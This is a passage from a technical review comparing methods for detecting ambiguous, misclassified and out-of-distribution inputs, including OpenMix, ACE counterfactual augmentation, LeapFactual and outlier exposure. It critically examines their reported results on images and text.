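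Strong blends worked better than weak ones in OpenMix. On one network, raising α from 0.1 to 10 reduced missed errors from 47% to 40% and raised accuracy from 92.8% to 95.0%. Real photographs made better outliers than random noise, but noise also gave a notable improvement. The improvement from noise fits the idea that the blends work by filling sparse regions, since noise has no content to learn from. OpenMix also helped on ImageNet subsets with 100, 200 and 500 classes, and on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its AUC-ROC was 0.80 against 0.73.

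A drawback of OpenMix is that it detects OOD inputs less reliably than outlier exposure does. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, OpenMix missed 30% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 5% for outlier exposure and 47% for ordinary training.

Better error detection need not come from ambiguous images. OpenMix might have become less confident about clear photographs that it misclassifies, such as a dog in an unusual pose, without improving on photographs that human judges disagree about. Outlier exposure's failure on errors also does not prove that it fails on ambiguity, although tight clusters would plausibly hurt there too, by pulling the odd-looking 5 in among the tidy ones. Researchers could check both possibilities with little extra work, because Zhu and colleagues tested on the same photographs that have human votes in CIFAR-10H.

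OpenMix's reject probability may also contain useful information that its score ignores. An image that could equally be a 5 or a 6 should ideally get 0.5 for each digit and 0 for "reject", while a 5 half hidden by something unfamiliar should get 0.5 for "5" and 0.5 for "reject". Both images would get the same score, because the score is the largest probability given to an ordinary class. A system that also used the reject probability could report the first image as "5 or 6" and request a better picture of the second.

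## Training on counterfactual images between classes

Mixup's overlaid photographs rarely look like real ambiguous objects. A counterfactual image is a single realistic picture, altered to move a classifier's output towards another class. For example, a program might lengthen the muzzle and change the ears in a photograph of a cat until the classifier is only 60% sure that it shows a cat. Such images can help explain which features a classifier relies on. Singla and colleagues use them as training data in a method called augmentation by counterfactual explanation (ACE), which fine-tunes an already trained classifier and needs no outliers.

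### The generator and its three losses

ACE's generator G takes an image x and a target output c, such as 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and returns an altered image x̂ = G(x, c). With more than two classes, c is zero for all but two. An encoder e compresses the image into latent codes, and a decoder combines these codes with c to draw the new image. The decoder is based on StyleGAN2, a network for generating realistic images. Singla and colleagues adapted it to accept any target between 0 and 1, whereas earlier versions of their generator allowed only fixed steps.

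The classifier f stays fixed while the generator trains. Three losses train the generator to make realistic images, to get the requested output from f, and to preserve the rest of the original image.

For realism, a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to maximise, and the generator to minimise, the average of

L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x̂)).

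For agreement with the classifier, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's output on the new image and the target:

L_f = Σₖ fₖ(x̂) log(fₖ(x̂)/cₖ).

It is zero only when f(x̂) = c. If the target is 0.6 for "cat" and the classifier gives 0.9, the loss is 0.23.

The third loss compares the original image with two reconstructions of it. The generator makes one reconstruction, G(x, f(x)), by asking for the output that the image already has, which should leave the image as it is. It makes the other, G(x̂, f(x)), by taking the altered image and asking for the original output, which should undo the change. For each reconstruction x̄, the loss is

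|x − x̄| + |e(x) − e(x̄)|,

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, first between pixels and then between latent codes. Without this loss, the generator could turn every cat into the same unrelated dog.

The total loss weights the realism and agreement losses by 10 each and the reconstruction loss by 100. It also includes a term from StyleGAN2 that makes the image change smoothly with its codes.

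### From generated images to a new classifier

To build the new training data, Singla and colleagues pick real images at random and generate four versions of each. Each version has a random target probability between 0 and 1 for the image's own class, and a second class gets the rest. If the original shows a cat and the second class is dog, lowering the target for cat changes the generated image from an ordinary cat, to an animal that could be either, to a dog. Each version's target c becomes its soft label.

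They then fine-tune the classifier for 5 to 10 passes on a mixture of 30% generated and 70% real images. The real images keep their hard labels, which should help the classifier stay certain about ordinary photographs, much as the unmixed images do in RegMixup. Since the targets are spread evenly, a fifth of the generated images, or 6% of the whole mixture, have labels between 40/60 and 60/40.

Singla and colleagues chose which version of the fine-tuned classifier to keep based on its calibration error and accuracy on the test set. They reported accuracy on the same test set, so it may be slightly too high.

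The discriminator gets a second use after training. If D(x) is below 0.5, the system rejects the input as far-OOD, and otherwise it uses the fine-tuned classifier. This worked well on most of the far-OOD images they tried, but the theory behind it is weak. The realism loss is at its maximum when

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of the image among real and generated images. Both are practically zero for a shoe shown to a digit classifier, so, as with emojis under outlier exposure, the result depends on how the network happens to generalise.

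The formula also implies that the system could reject ambiguous inputs as far-OOD, because the generator produces many images between classes, while real ones may be rare. If a certain kind of ambiguous digit is three times as common among generated images as among real ones, the ideal D is 0.25, and the system would reject the digit. Singla and colleagues compared the discriminator's scores on far-OOD images with its scores on in-distribution images in general, so their results do not measure how often the system rejects ambiguous ones.

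### Removing one loss at a time

To find out whether ACE needs all three losses, they trained three more generators for cats and dogs, each without one of the losses:

| Loss removed | Generated images | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | blurred and unrealistic | does not separate ambiguous or near-OOD images from the rest |
| Agreement with the classifier | realistic, but the classifier's output does not follow c | entropy on in-distribution images changes markedly |
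| Reconstruction | no gradual change from the original | does not separate ambiguous or near-OOD images from the rest |

The discriminator was also worse at detecting far-OOD images in all three cases. The second row has a simple explanation. Without the agreement loss, an image may still show an obvious cat while its label gives "cat" a probability of only 0.3, so the discriminator trains on many wrong labels. The experiment covers only one pair of well-separated classes, so the losses may matter more or less on harder tasks.

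Singla and colleagues also tested the cat-and-dog, digit and skin-lesion classifiers against three adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a classifier. The fine-tuned classifiers had a higher AUC-ROC for the classification task than the originals under all three attacks, but the researchers did not thoroughly investigate why.

### Why a perfect generator should change nothing

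The agreement loss makes it unclear why training on the generated images would change the classifier. With c as the label, the cross-entropy gradient for each logit is fₖ(x̂) − cₖ. If the generator meets its target exactly, the classifier already gives every generated image its intended label, f(x̂) = c, and this gradient is zero. With more than two classes, the match cannot be exact, because c contains zeros and a softmax output does not. But the remaining gradient only moves the small probabilities of the other classes to the two intended classes.

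The loss on the real images still has non-zero gradients, so fine-tuning will change the classifier, and the generated images will then pull it back towards its old outputs. This could prevent the hard labels from making the classifier even more overconfident between classes, but it doesn't explain why the classifier would become less confident there than it was before fine-tuning.

Yet Singla and colleagues report that fine-tuning widened the uncertain region on a toy dataset of 2,000 points in two crescents, where the original classifier was uncertain only along its boundary. On skin lesions, ACE lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points, which would be surprising if the new labels had all agreed with the old classifier.

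The generator probably misses its targets, often in a way that helps. Its targets are hard to hit because an overconfident classifier switches abruptly from one class to another. Wang, Ru and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation*, generated knee X-rays between grades of arthritis and compared their classifier's boundary to "a narrow and steep cliff", where a very small step could move the probability of the new grade from below 0.5 to 0.8 or more.

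Suppose a smooth series of images runs from a clear dog at t = −1 to a clear cat at t = 1, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−50t)). This probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only in the middle 9% of the series. A perfect generator would have to place 98% of its images there, and they would look nearly identical. A generator that spaced its images evenly would place the image with a target of 0.6 at t = 0.2, where the classifier's probability for "cat" is above 99.99%. Training on that image with the label 0.6 would greatly lower the classifier's confidence.

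If this explanation is right, ACE improves the classifier because the generator partly fails to meet one of its three objectives. The labels would then be more like mixup's, measuring how far an image has moved from one class towards the other rather than the classifier's prediction for it. They would be right only if people's judgements changed at the same rate as the image.

Singla and colleagues do not discuss the problem. They hypothesise that training on the generated images broadens the boundary, and they support this with results but do not explain how it happens. Labelling each generated image with the classifier's actual output f(x̂) instead of c would be an informative test. If uncertainty improved just as much, the missed targets could not be the cause. Fine-tuning on real images alone for the same number of passes would be another useful test, because choosing the final version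 by calibration error favours a less overconfident classifier whatever the training data.

### Labels that follow the wrong boundary

Another weakness of the labels is that the agreement loss ties them to the old classifier's output, and that classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place. Ideally, the label of a generated image would be the true label distribution, p(y|x̂).

In a series of digits, the lower curve of a 5 might gradually close to form a 6. People might be evenly split when the loop is 80% closed, while the classifier switches from "5" to "6" at 60%. An accurate generator would then give the digit at 60% equal probabilities for "5" and "6", though nearly everyone would read it as a 5. The digit at 80%, which people find ambiguous, would get a label that strongly favours "6". The real images in the training mixture could correct this only if enough of them lie in that region,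 but then the original training should already have placed the boundary better.

The ambiguity test may not reveal the error either, because the MC Dropout network that marked the test images may have learned a similar boundary from the same data.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it matters when a classifier's learned boundary differs from the true one. The method edits an image's latent code in small steps, repeatedly removing some of the information about the current class and then adding information about the target class. A standard counterfactual stops soon after the classifier changes its answer. A "reliable counterfactual", as the paper calls it, takes further steps into the target class to get past the true boundary as well as the learned one.

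They tested both kinds on photographs of galaxies in ten classes, such as round and cigar-shaped. A weak classifier learned from 20% of the training set and a strong one from all of it. For every image in the smaller set, they generated a counterfactual for each of the other nine classes, using the weak classifier as the guide. They then trained again on the smaller set plus some or all of these images, labelled with the target class:

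| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% of the real images | 81.1% |
| the same, plus a tenth of the standard counterfactuals | 79.8% |
| the same, plus all the standard counterfactuals | 79.7% |
| the same, plus a tenth of the reliable counterfactuals | 81.6% |
| the same, plus all the reliable counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| all the real images | 85.3% |

Training on standard counterfactuals reduced accuracy, while training on reliable ones closed almost a third of the gap to the strong classifier. The weak classifier assigned 98% of the standard counterfactuals to their target class, but the strong classifier agreed on only 47%. Its agreement rose to 82% for reliable counterfactuals.

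The gain somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Cao and colleagues chose the size and number of the extra steps by how often the strong classifier agreed. That classifier was trained on the whole training set, so someone with only a fifth of the data could not tune the method this way.

The harm from standard counterfactuals also does not carry over directly to ACE, because Cao and colleagues gave an image just past the boundary a hard label for its new class, whereas ACE would give it a roughly even split. An even split might be right on average, because the strong classifier agrees about half the time. It could still be wrong for most individual images, if half of them are clearly in the target class and the others clearly are not. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the galaxies are such a mixture or are all truly ambiguous.

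Reliable counterfactuals don't provide training data for ambiguity either. The program moves an image past the true boundary by making it more typical of the target class, without locating that boundary. The resulting examples are clearer, so they suit hard labels and can raise accuracy. But the program doesn't produce digits that people would split 60/40 between two classes, with labels that record that split.

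Retraining alone can also shift a classifier's learned boundary. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained network fixed and used it to turn each input into a list of numbers, its embedding. They then trained several linear classifiers on these embeddings, varying only the random starting weights. For each embedding, they searched for a nearby point with a different predicted class, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The share of successful searches varied substantially between the classifiers, but their accuracy was nearly the same.

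This suggests that two equally accurate classifiers could lead ACE to give the same picture different labels, such as 0.5 and 0.8. At least one label would be wrong, because the picture's true ambiguity doesn't depend on the classifier. This is an inference, because Gemou and colleagues generated no images and measured successful searches rather than soft labels. The differences they found probably also depend on when training stopped, since the loss of a regularised linear classifier has only one minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, so retraining a whole network may well move the boundary more.

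Gemou and colleagues also checked whether successful searches ended near real examples of the new class. Some searches ended in regions with little data, where an even split between the classes would not be evidence of in-distribution ambiguity. ACE's realism loss is meant to keep its images out of such regions.

One solution is to take the labels from another source, as AmbiGuess and variMNIST do. For example, people could label ACE's images of cats and dogs, but medical images would need specialists.

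### X-rays between grades of arthritis

Wang and colleagues work on grading knee arthritis from X-rays, a task where ambiguity is common. Doctors assign grades from 0 to 4 and often disagree, and grade 1 officially means "doubtful".

Their program encodes an X-ray as a latent code z and moves it step by step in the direction

(1 − λ) · v_manifold + λ · v_boundary,

with some random noise. The vector v_boundary points the way in which a frozen classifier's probability for the new grade rises fastest relative to the old one. The vector v_manifold points towards more typical X-rays, according to a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The constant λ sets the balance. The program saves ten images along each path of 1,000 steps, and the diffusion model then removes artefacts from them. This last stage brought the images much closer to real X-rays.

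Each image gets a label based on the frozen classifier's probabilities at that point on the path. An additional loss penalizes the squared difference between the new classifier's output and the frozen one's on the generated images. If the new classifier starts as a copy of the frozen one, this loss and its gradient are initially zero, just as with a perfect ACE generator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen classifier has limitations, but value it as a stable anchor. The additional loss also discourages the new classifier from correcting any mistakes the frozen one makes near the boundary.

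They measured accuracy for six kinds of network on two large collections of patients. The gains below are averages over these twelve comparisons for each pair of grades:

| Grades to tell apart | Accuracy without generated images | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 59–69% | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 67–77% | 2.4 |
| 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 | 84–91% | 1.0 |

The generated images helped in nearly every comparison, but least with grades 0 and 1, where accuracy was lowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that grade 1 lies closer to grade 0 than to grade 2 in their latent space, which makes the boundary between 0 and 1 poorly defined.

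The gain in accuracy may also be small because many of these X-rays are truly ambiguous. When doctors are split 60/40 on a kind of X-ray, no classifier can match their labels more than 60% of the time. Better training could still make a classifier less overconfident about such X-rays without changing its accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not report whether this happened. They also compared training only with and without their generated images, so the gains could partly come from more varied X-rays rather than from generating images near the boundary between classes.

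### A new generator for each classifier

ACE's generator is trained for one classifier, and its discriminator takes some of that classifier's internal features as an extra input, so replacing the classifier requires retraining both the generator and the discriminator. Cao and colleagues describe such training as resource-intensive and complex for conditional generators in general. Singla and colleagues kept the work manageable by using StyleGAN2's default settings throughout and about half of each classifier's training data.

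Fine-tuning also makes the generator out of date, because its targets are based on the classifier before fine-tuning. A second round of ACE would therefore need a new generator. Wang and colleagues mention that Ye and colleagues, in earlier work on Alzheimer's disease, avoided a fixed generator by using the generator and classifier together to search for the hardest counterfactuals over several rounds.

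LeapFactual needs less training because it reuses a general image generator and trains only a smaller network to move between latent codes. Training this network on one A100 graphics processor took about 80 seconds for digits, two hours for galaxies and 22 hours for high-resolution faces. The network still learns from one classifier's predictions, so it too must be retrained when the classifier changes.

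After training, ACE takes fairly little compute to run. Each input needs one pass through the fine-tuned classifier, one through the discriminator, and probably one through the old classifier to get the features the discriminator uses. An ensemble of five networks needs five passes but no image generator.

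## How outlier exposure compares with other methods

Singla and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ACE, mixup and several other methods on the same ambiguous inputs. In their results, outlier exposure made these inputs harder to detect, even where it made OOD inputs much easier to detect. Some of their figures are inconsistent or impossible, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

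### Ambiguous inputs in four datasets

The four tasks were to tell cats from dogs in close-up portraits, read the digits 0 to 6 in Dirty-MNIST, judge whether people in CelebA portraits are young and whether they are smiling, and separate common moles from two other kinds of skin lesion. The ordinary classifier was a DenseNet, a standard image network. The ambiguous inputs were the 5 to 10% of test images with the highest MC Dropout entropy. Each cell gives the AUC-ROC for telling these from the other test images, followed by the TNR@TPR95:

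| Method | Cats and dogs | Dirty-MNIST | CelebA | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.87 / 49% | 0.96 / 29% | 0.73 / 17% | 0.82 / 21% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.85 / 41% | 0.63 / 18% | 0.53 / 5% | 0.73 / 13% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.69 / 30% | 0.39 / 12% | 0.53 / 5% | 0.64 / 17% |
| Mixup | 0.80 / 36% | 0.94 / 26% | 0.74 / 15% | 0.84 / 31% |
| DUQ | 0.67 / 26% | 0.67 / 24% | 0.65 / 14% | 0.81 / 30% |
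| DDU | 0.74 / 20% | 0.65 / 21% | 0.67 / 11% | 0.79 / 26% |
| ACE | 0.91 / 51% | 0.86 / 34% | 0.74 / 22% | 0.84 / 72% |
| MC Dropout | 0.87 / 52% | 0.75 / 36% | 0.73 / 20% | 0.85 / 44% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.98 / 52% | 0.98 / 35% | 0.84 / 18% | 0.86 / 40% |

Outlier exposure scored below the ordinary classifier on both measures in all four tasks. For cats and dogs, the AUC-ROC fell by 0.02, which could easily be chance because the ordinary classifier's score has a spread of 0.04. The drop of 0.09 on skin lesions is somewhat larger than the spread there, and the drop of 0.33 on digits is far larger. Worse classification does not explain these losses, because outlier exposure slightly raised accuracy on every task except CelebA, for example from 95.7% to 96.3% on the digits.

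Dilution may explain why the digits were affected most. With seven classes, a clear digit whose ideal output is 18% uniform already has as much entropy as a perfect two-way tie. In a two-class task, the same dilution gives a clear image an output of 91% to 9%, which still has much lower entropy than a tie. If dilution is the cause, the gap between the top two probabilities should still identify most of the ambiguous digits, because the uniform part adds equally to both and cancels. Singla and colleagues appear to have used only entropy, so their results cannot show whether dilution is the cause.

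Extra training is another possible cause. Outlier exposure often continues the training of a finished classifier, which gives the network more time to memorise the hard labels of ambiguous digits. Ruling this out would require a comparison with a classifier that had the same extra training but no outliers.

The results also confirm that energy is a poor score for ambiguity. When Singla and colleagues scored the same ordinary classifier by energy instead of entropy, the AUC-ROC stayed at 0.87 for cats and dogs but fell from 0.96 to 0.80 on digits, from 0.73 to 0.57 on CelebA, and from 0.82 to 0.77 on skin lesions. Energy fine-tuning lowered it further, to 0.39 on digits. Because this is below 0.5, the ambiguous digits usually looked more familiar than the ordinary ones. The fine-tuned network's softmax output may still have reflected the ambiguity, but Singla and colleagues presumably scored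 the network by energy, which would not reveal it.

Mixup made little difference to the AUC-ROC except on cats and dogs, where it did worse than ordinary training. The ensemble had the highest AUC-ROC on every task, but the highest TNR only on cats and dogs.

### Whether ACE beats the other single-pass methods

Singla and colleagues claim that ACE outperformed all other methods that need only one pass through a network, on both measures and all four datasets. This is true of the TNR, although for cats and dogs ACE detected only slightly more of the ambiguous portraits (50.8%) than the ordinary classifier scored by energy (49.0%).

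For AUC-ROC, the claim holds only for cats and dogs. On digits, ACE scored 0.86, while the ordinary classifier scored 0.96 and mixup and temperature scaling both scored 0.94. ACE tied with mixup on CelebA, and with both mixup and temperature scaling on skin lesions.

ACE's best result is on skin lesions, where the TNR rose from 21% to 72%, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.2%. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are ambiguous by the MC Dropout criterion. At the 95% threshold, each classifier flags 45 unambiguous lesions by mistake, but ACE flags 72 of the ambiguous ones and the ordinary classifier flags 21. ACE also misclassifies about 47 more lesions than the ordinary classifier. Some of those may be among the lesions it flags, and a doctor could correct them, but the published figures do not show how many.

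The clinic could avoid this trade-off by taking the diagnosis from the original classifier and using the ACE classifier only to decide which lesions to flag. This would add little computation, because ACE's discriminator already uses features from the original classifier. It would also help on CelebA, where ACE lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 86.8%.

### The same methods on OOD inputs

On OOD inputs, outlier exposure did much better. ACE's scores in this table come from its discriminator for far-OOD inputs and from the classifier's entropy for near-OOD ones. All figures are AUC-ROCs:

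| Classifier and test inputs | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs: wild animals (near) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Cats and dogs: CIFAR-10 (far) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cats and dogs: celebrities (far) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Digits 0–6: digits 7–9 (near) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Digits 0–6: house numbers (far) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
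| Digits 0–6: clothing (far) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CelebA: children (near) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| CelebA: animals (far) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CelebA: CIFAR-10 (far) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Skin: other lesions (near) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Skin: celebrities (far) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Skin: simulated skin textures (far) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

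The trade-off is clearest on digits. Outlier exposure detected house numbers and clothing almost perfectly and improved the detection of unseen digits, but it made ambiguous digits much harder to detect. On skin lesions, it raised the detection score for celebrity portraits from 0.66 to 0.99 but lowered the score for ambiguous lesions from 0.82 to 0.73. It did not improve detection of unseen lesion types.

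On CelebA, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training on all three OOD sets. Something probably went wrong in this run, so its poor result on ambiguous faces is weak evidence of what outlier exposure does when it works. The task may be part of the problem, because a person can be both young and smiling, whereas classes are normally mutually exclusive. It is therefore not obvious what a "uniform" output for an outlier should be.

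Two of the OOD sets are also questionable. The CIFAR-10 images shown to the cat-and-dog classifier are also of cats and dogs, but much smaller and blurrier. With outlier exposure, the classifier rejected 99.5% of them at the 95% threshold, compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier. The table counts this as a success, but it is a failure for anyone who wants the classifier to recognise cats in poor photographs. The children shown to the CelebA classifier are up to 11 years old, so "young" is the right answer. The ordinary classifier flagged only 1.25% of them, and its confidence may have been justified.

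### How far to trust the figures

The most basic weakness is that MC Dropout, rather than people, marked which inputs were ambiguous. This puts any method that changes the ranking, including outlier exposure, at a disadvantage. But it is unclear how large the disadvantage is, because MC Dropout itself scored only 0.75 on the digits, far below the ordinary classifier's 0.96.

The classification accuracy on Dirty-MNIST raises another doubt. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the same mixture of ordinary and synthetic digits, and these classified 97% of the ordinary test digits correctly but only 72% of the synthetic ones. That would average about 85% on a test set with equal numbers of both, but Singla and colleagues report 95.7% for their ordinary classifier. Leaving out the digits 7 to 9 makes the task easier, but probably not by that much. If their classifier was also 97% and 72% accurate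 on the two kinds of digits, only about 5% of the test digits could be synthetic. Or Singla and colleagues may have scored the synthetic digits against their most probable label instead of a randomly drawn one. The two explanations imply quite different test sets, and it is unclear which one was used to measure the 0.63 for outlier exposure.

Singla and colleagues do not name the auxiliary outliers they used, so their results for both ambiguity detection and OOD detection are hard to interpret. If the outliers resembled the ambiguous images, we would expect ambiguity detection to get worse, and better outliers might avoid this. If they resembled the OOD test images, the near-perfect OOD scores are too optimistic. Using ordinary photographs as outliers for the skin-lesion classifier could explain why the score was higher for celebrity portraits (0.99) than for skin textures (0.81), but this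 is a guess.

Some of the spreads cannot be right as printed. Energy fine-tuning on cats and dogs has an AUC-ROC of 0.69 with a spread of 1.28. AUC-ROCs from five runs must lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.55. The spreads in such rows are probably in percentage points, unlike the averages. The scale matters for outlier exposure on CelebA, which has an AUC-ROC of 0.53 with a spread of 0.46. The runs were almost identical if that spread is in percentage points, but varied about as much as possible if it is on the same scale as the average.

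The OOD results contain further contradictions. When the cat-and-dog classifier was fine-tuned with energy, its AUC-ROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 but its TNR was 0.66%. A TNR that low limits the AUC-ROC to 0.95, so at least one figure is probably a misprint. The TNR also sets a lower limit on the AUC-ROC. At false-alarm rates above 5%, the ROC curve is at least as high as the TNR, so the AUC-ROC must be at least 0.95 times the TNR. For MC Dropout on CelebA, with animals as the OOD inputs, the TNR is 91.7%, so the AUC-ROC should be at least 0.87, but Singla and colleagues report 0.86.

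Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning also have the same scores on ambiguous faces, an AUC-ROC of 0.53 and a TNR of 5.06%. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 0.50 and 5%. Both methods may have failed completely on this task, which would make the match less surprising, but a copying error is also possible.

The comparison seems unfair to DDU, because DDU is meant to detect ambiguity by softmax entropy, and Singla and colleagues describe scoring it by kernel distance. By that measure, a familiar but ambiguous digit should count as familiar, so a low AUC-ROC on ambiguous inputs is not a failure. DDU also did badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its AUC-ROC for telling Dirty-MNIST from clothing images was 0.85, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had measured 0.999. Softmax entropy in an ordinary network gave similar results in both studies, 0.87 and about 0.84, so the data probably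 don't explain the difference. The DDU classifier's accuracy on CelebA was only 70%, 19 points below the ordinary classifier's, which suggests that its training had gone wrong.

### Sixteen detectors on AmbiGuess images

Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detectors on AmbiGuess images, whose labels do not depend on the detectors. They trained four kinds of network, including a DenseNet, on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess images, and repeated the training five times. They measured how well the detectors separated ordinary test images from ambiguous ones, corrupted ones, and images from the wrong dataset, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier.

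Three of the detectors measure "surprise", meaning how unusual the activity inside the network is compared with its activity on the training data. One of these, MDSA, measures the distance to the training images of the predicted class, adjusted for how widely they spread. Another, LSA, estimates the density of training images around the new one. The table gives average AUC-ROCs for a selection of detectors:

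| Detector | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Clothing as digits | Ambiguous clothing | Corrupted clothing | Digits as clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Maximum probability | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gap between top two | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MC Dropout, entropy | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
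| Ensemble of 20, entropy | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of 20, mutual information | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Plain softmax entropy detected ambiguous images at least as well as every other detector, and the other simple softmax scores performed almost identically. This agrees with the ordinary classifier's 0.96 on Dirty-MNIST. The results were fairly stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.015 between runs.

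These results do not support the ensemble's lead in the four-dataset comparison. An ensemble of 20 networks did no better than a single network on ambiguous digits and slightly worse on ambiguous clothing. The difference may arise because the four-dataset comparison used an MC Dropout network to mark images as ambiguous. Averaging over several networks reduces the random quirks in a single network's entropy, so an ensemble may agree better with the MC Dropout network without being better at finding images that people would dispute.

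The surprise detectors scored far below 0.5 on ambiguous images, which means they rated those images as less surprising than ordinary ones. A system with two scores can therefore reject images with a high MDSA score, which removes most unrelated images and keeps most ambiguous ones, and then find the ambiguous ones by their entropy. Mutual information would be a worse first check for digits, because it often gives ambiguous digits a higher score than ordinary ones. Weiss and colleagues likewise conclude that developers need several different detectors. A single detector can be limited by its training data. An autoencoder trained on digits made large errors on clothing, but one trained on clothing reconstructed the simpler digits well enough that they did not stand out.

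The very low surprise scores also suggest a problem with the test. If ambiguous images were as familiar as ordinary ones, the AUC-ROC would be near 0.5, not 0.17. AmbiGuess images probably look smoother and more alike than real handwriting, as autoencoder images often do, so they lie closer together inside the network. A classifier trained on them could learn to divide its output between classes whenever it detects this smoothness, so softmax entropy may score below 0.97 on real ambiguous digits.

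The networks' probabilities were also somewhat off. Their average entropy on the ambiguous digits was 1.22, higher than an even split between two classes would give with either natural or base-2 logarithms. So the networks must have given noticeable probability to digits outside the intended pair.

### Errors and human disagreement in text

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, used text instead of images to test whether uncertainty scores still detect errors when the inputs are ambiguous. Their own method keeps a small language model fixed and trains separate parts on top of it, including one to predict how ambiguous the label is and another to predict the size of the classifier's errors.

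One test used MAQA*, a set of questions that can have several correct answers. Each question comes with probabilities for its answers, estimated from a large collection of text. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the questions by the entropy of these probabilities. "Low" means below 0.5, which corresponds to an 80/20 split between two answers, and "high" means at least 1.5, about as uncertain as an even split between four or five. The table gives the AUC-ROC for telling wrong answers from right ones:

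| Method | Low ambiguity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MC Dropout | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Separately trained scores | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The ensemble and MC Dropout detected errors moderately well on clear questions and hardly at all on highly ambiguous ones. Two methods designed for language models did no better. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since no score can predict which of several equally good answers was recorded as correct. But the separately trained error score reached 0.65, so some errors on ambiguous questions must have been predictable.

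That advantage is uncertain, because a related test in the same work used only 500 questions. If the test that showed the advantage used the same questions, divided evenly, each AUC-ROC has a standard error of about 0.05. The result still helps to interpret tests of misclassification detection, because a method's average score depends partly on how many ambiguous inputs the test set contains.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared ambiguity scores with the entropy of annotators' votes on three collections: reviews, hate speech and emotions. The rank correlations were:

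| Method | Reviews | Hate speech | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| MC Dropout | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Score trained on vote entropy | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The method in the last row has an advantage, since it was trained to predict the same quantity the test measures. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and present the question sets as a more independent check, but they also describe the entropy of the answer probabilities as the training signal for those sets, so the check does not seem to be independent. The method's correlation there was 0.45 on MAQA* and 0.42 on a second set, AmbigQA*, against 0.25 and 0.21 for the ensemble. The results do show that a network can learn to predict disagreement on new inputs if it is trained on examples of disagreement.

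The ensemble's correlations with human votes are in the same modest range as those that Singh and Pakrashi found for image classifiers and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found on ImageNet. Training on votes helped far less in the earlier study of faces. This may be partly because the face networks were adapted to their task in full, while the language model stayed fixed.

Neither Weiss and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues tested outlier exposure. Their results support using softmax entropy on familiar inputs and training on human votes where available, but cannot confirm the losses that Singla and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure did not improve error detection, which is consistent with those losses but only indirect evidence about ambiguity.
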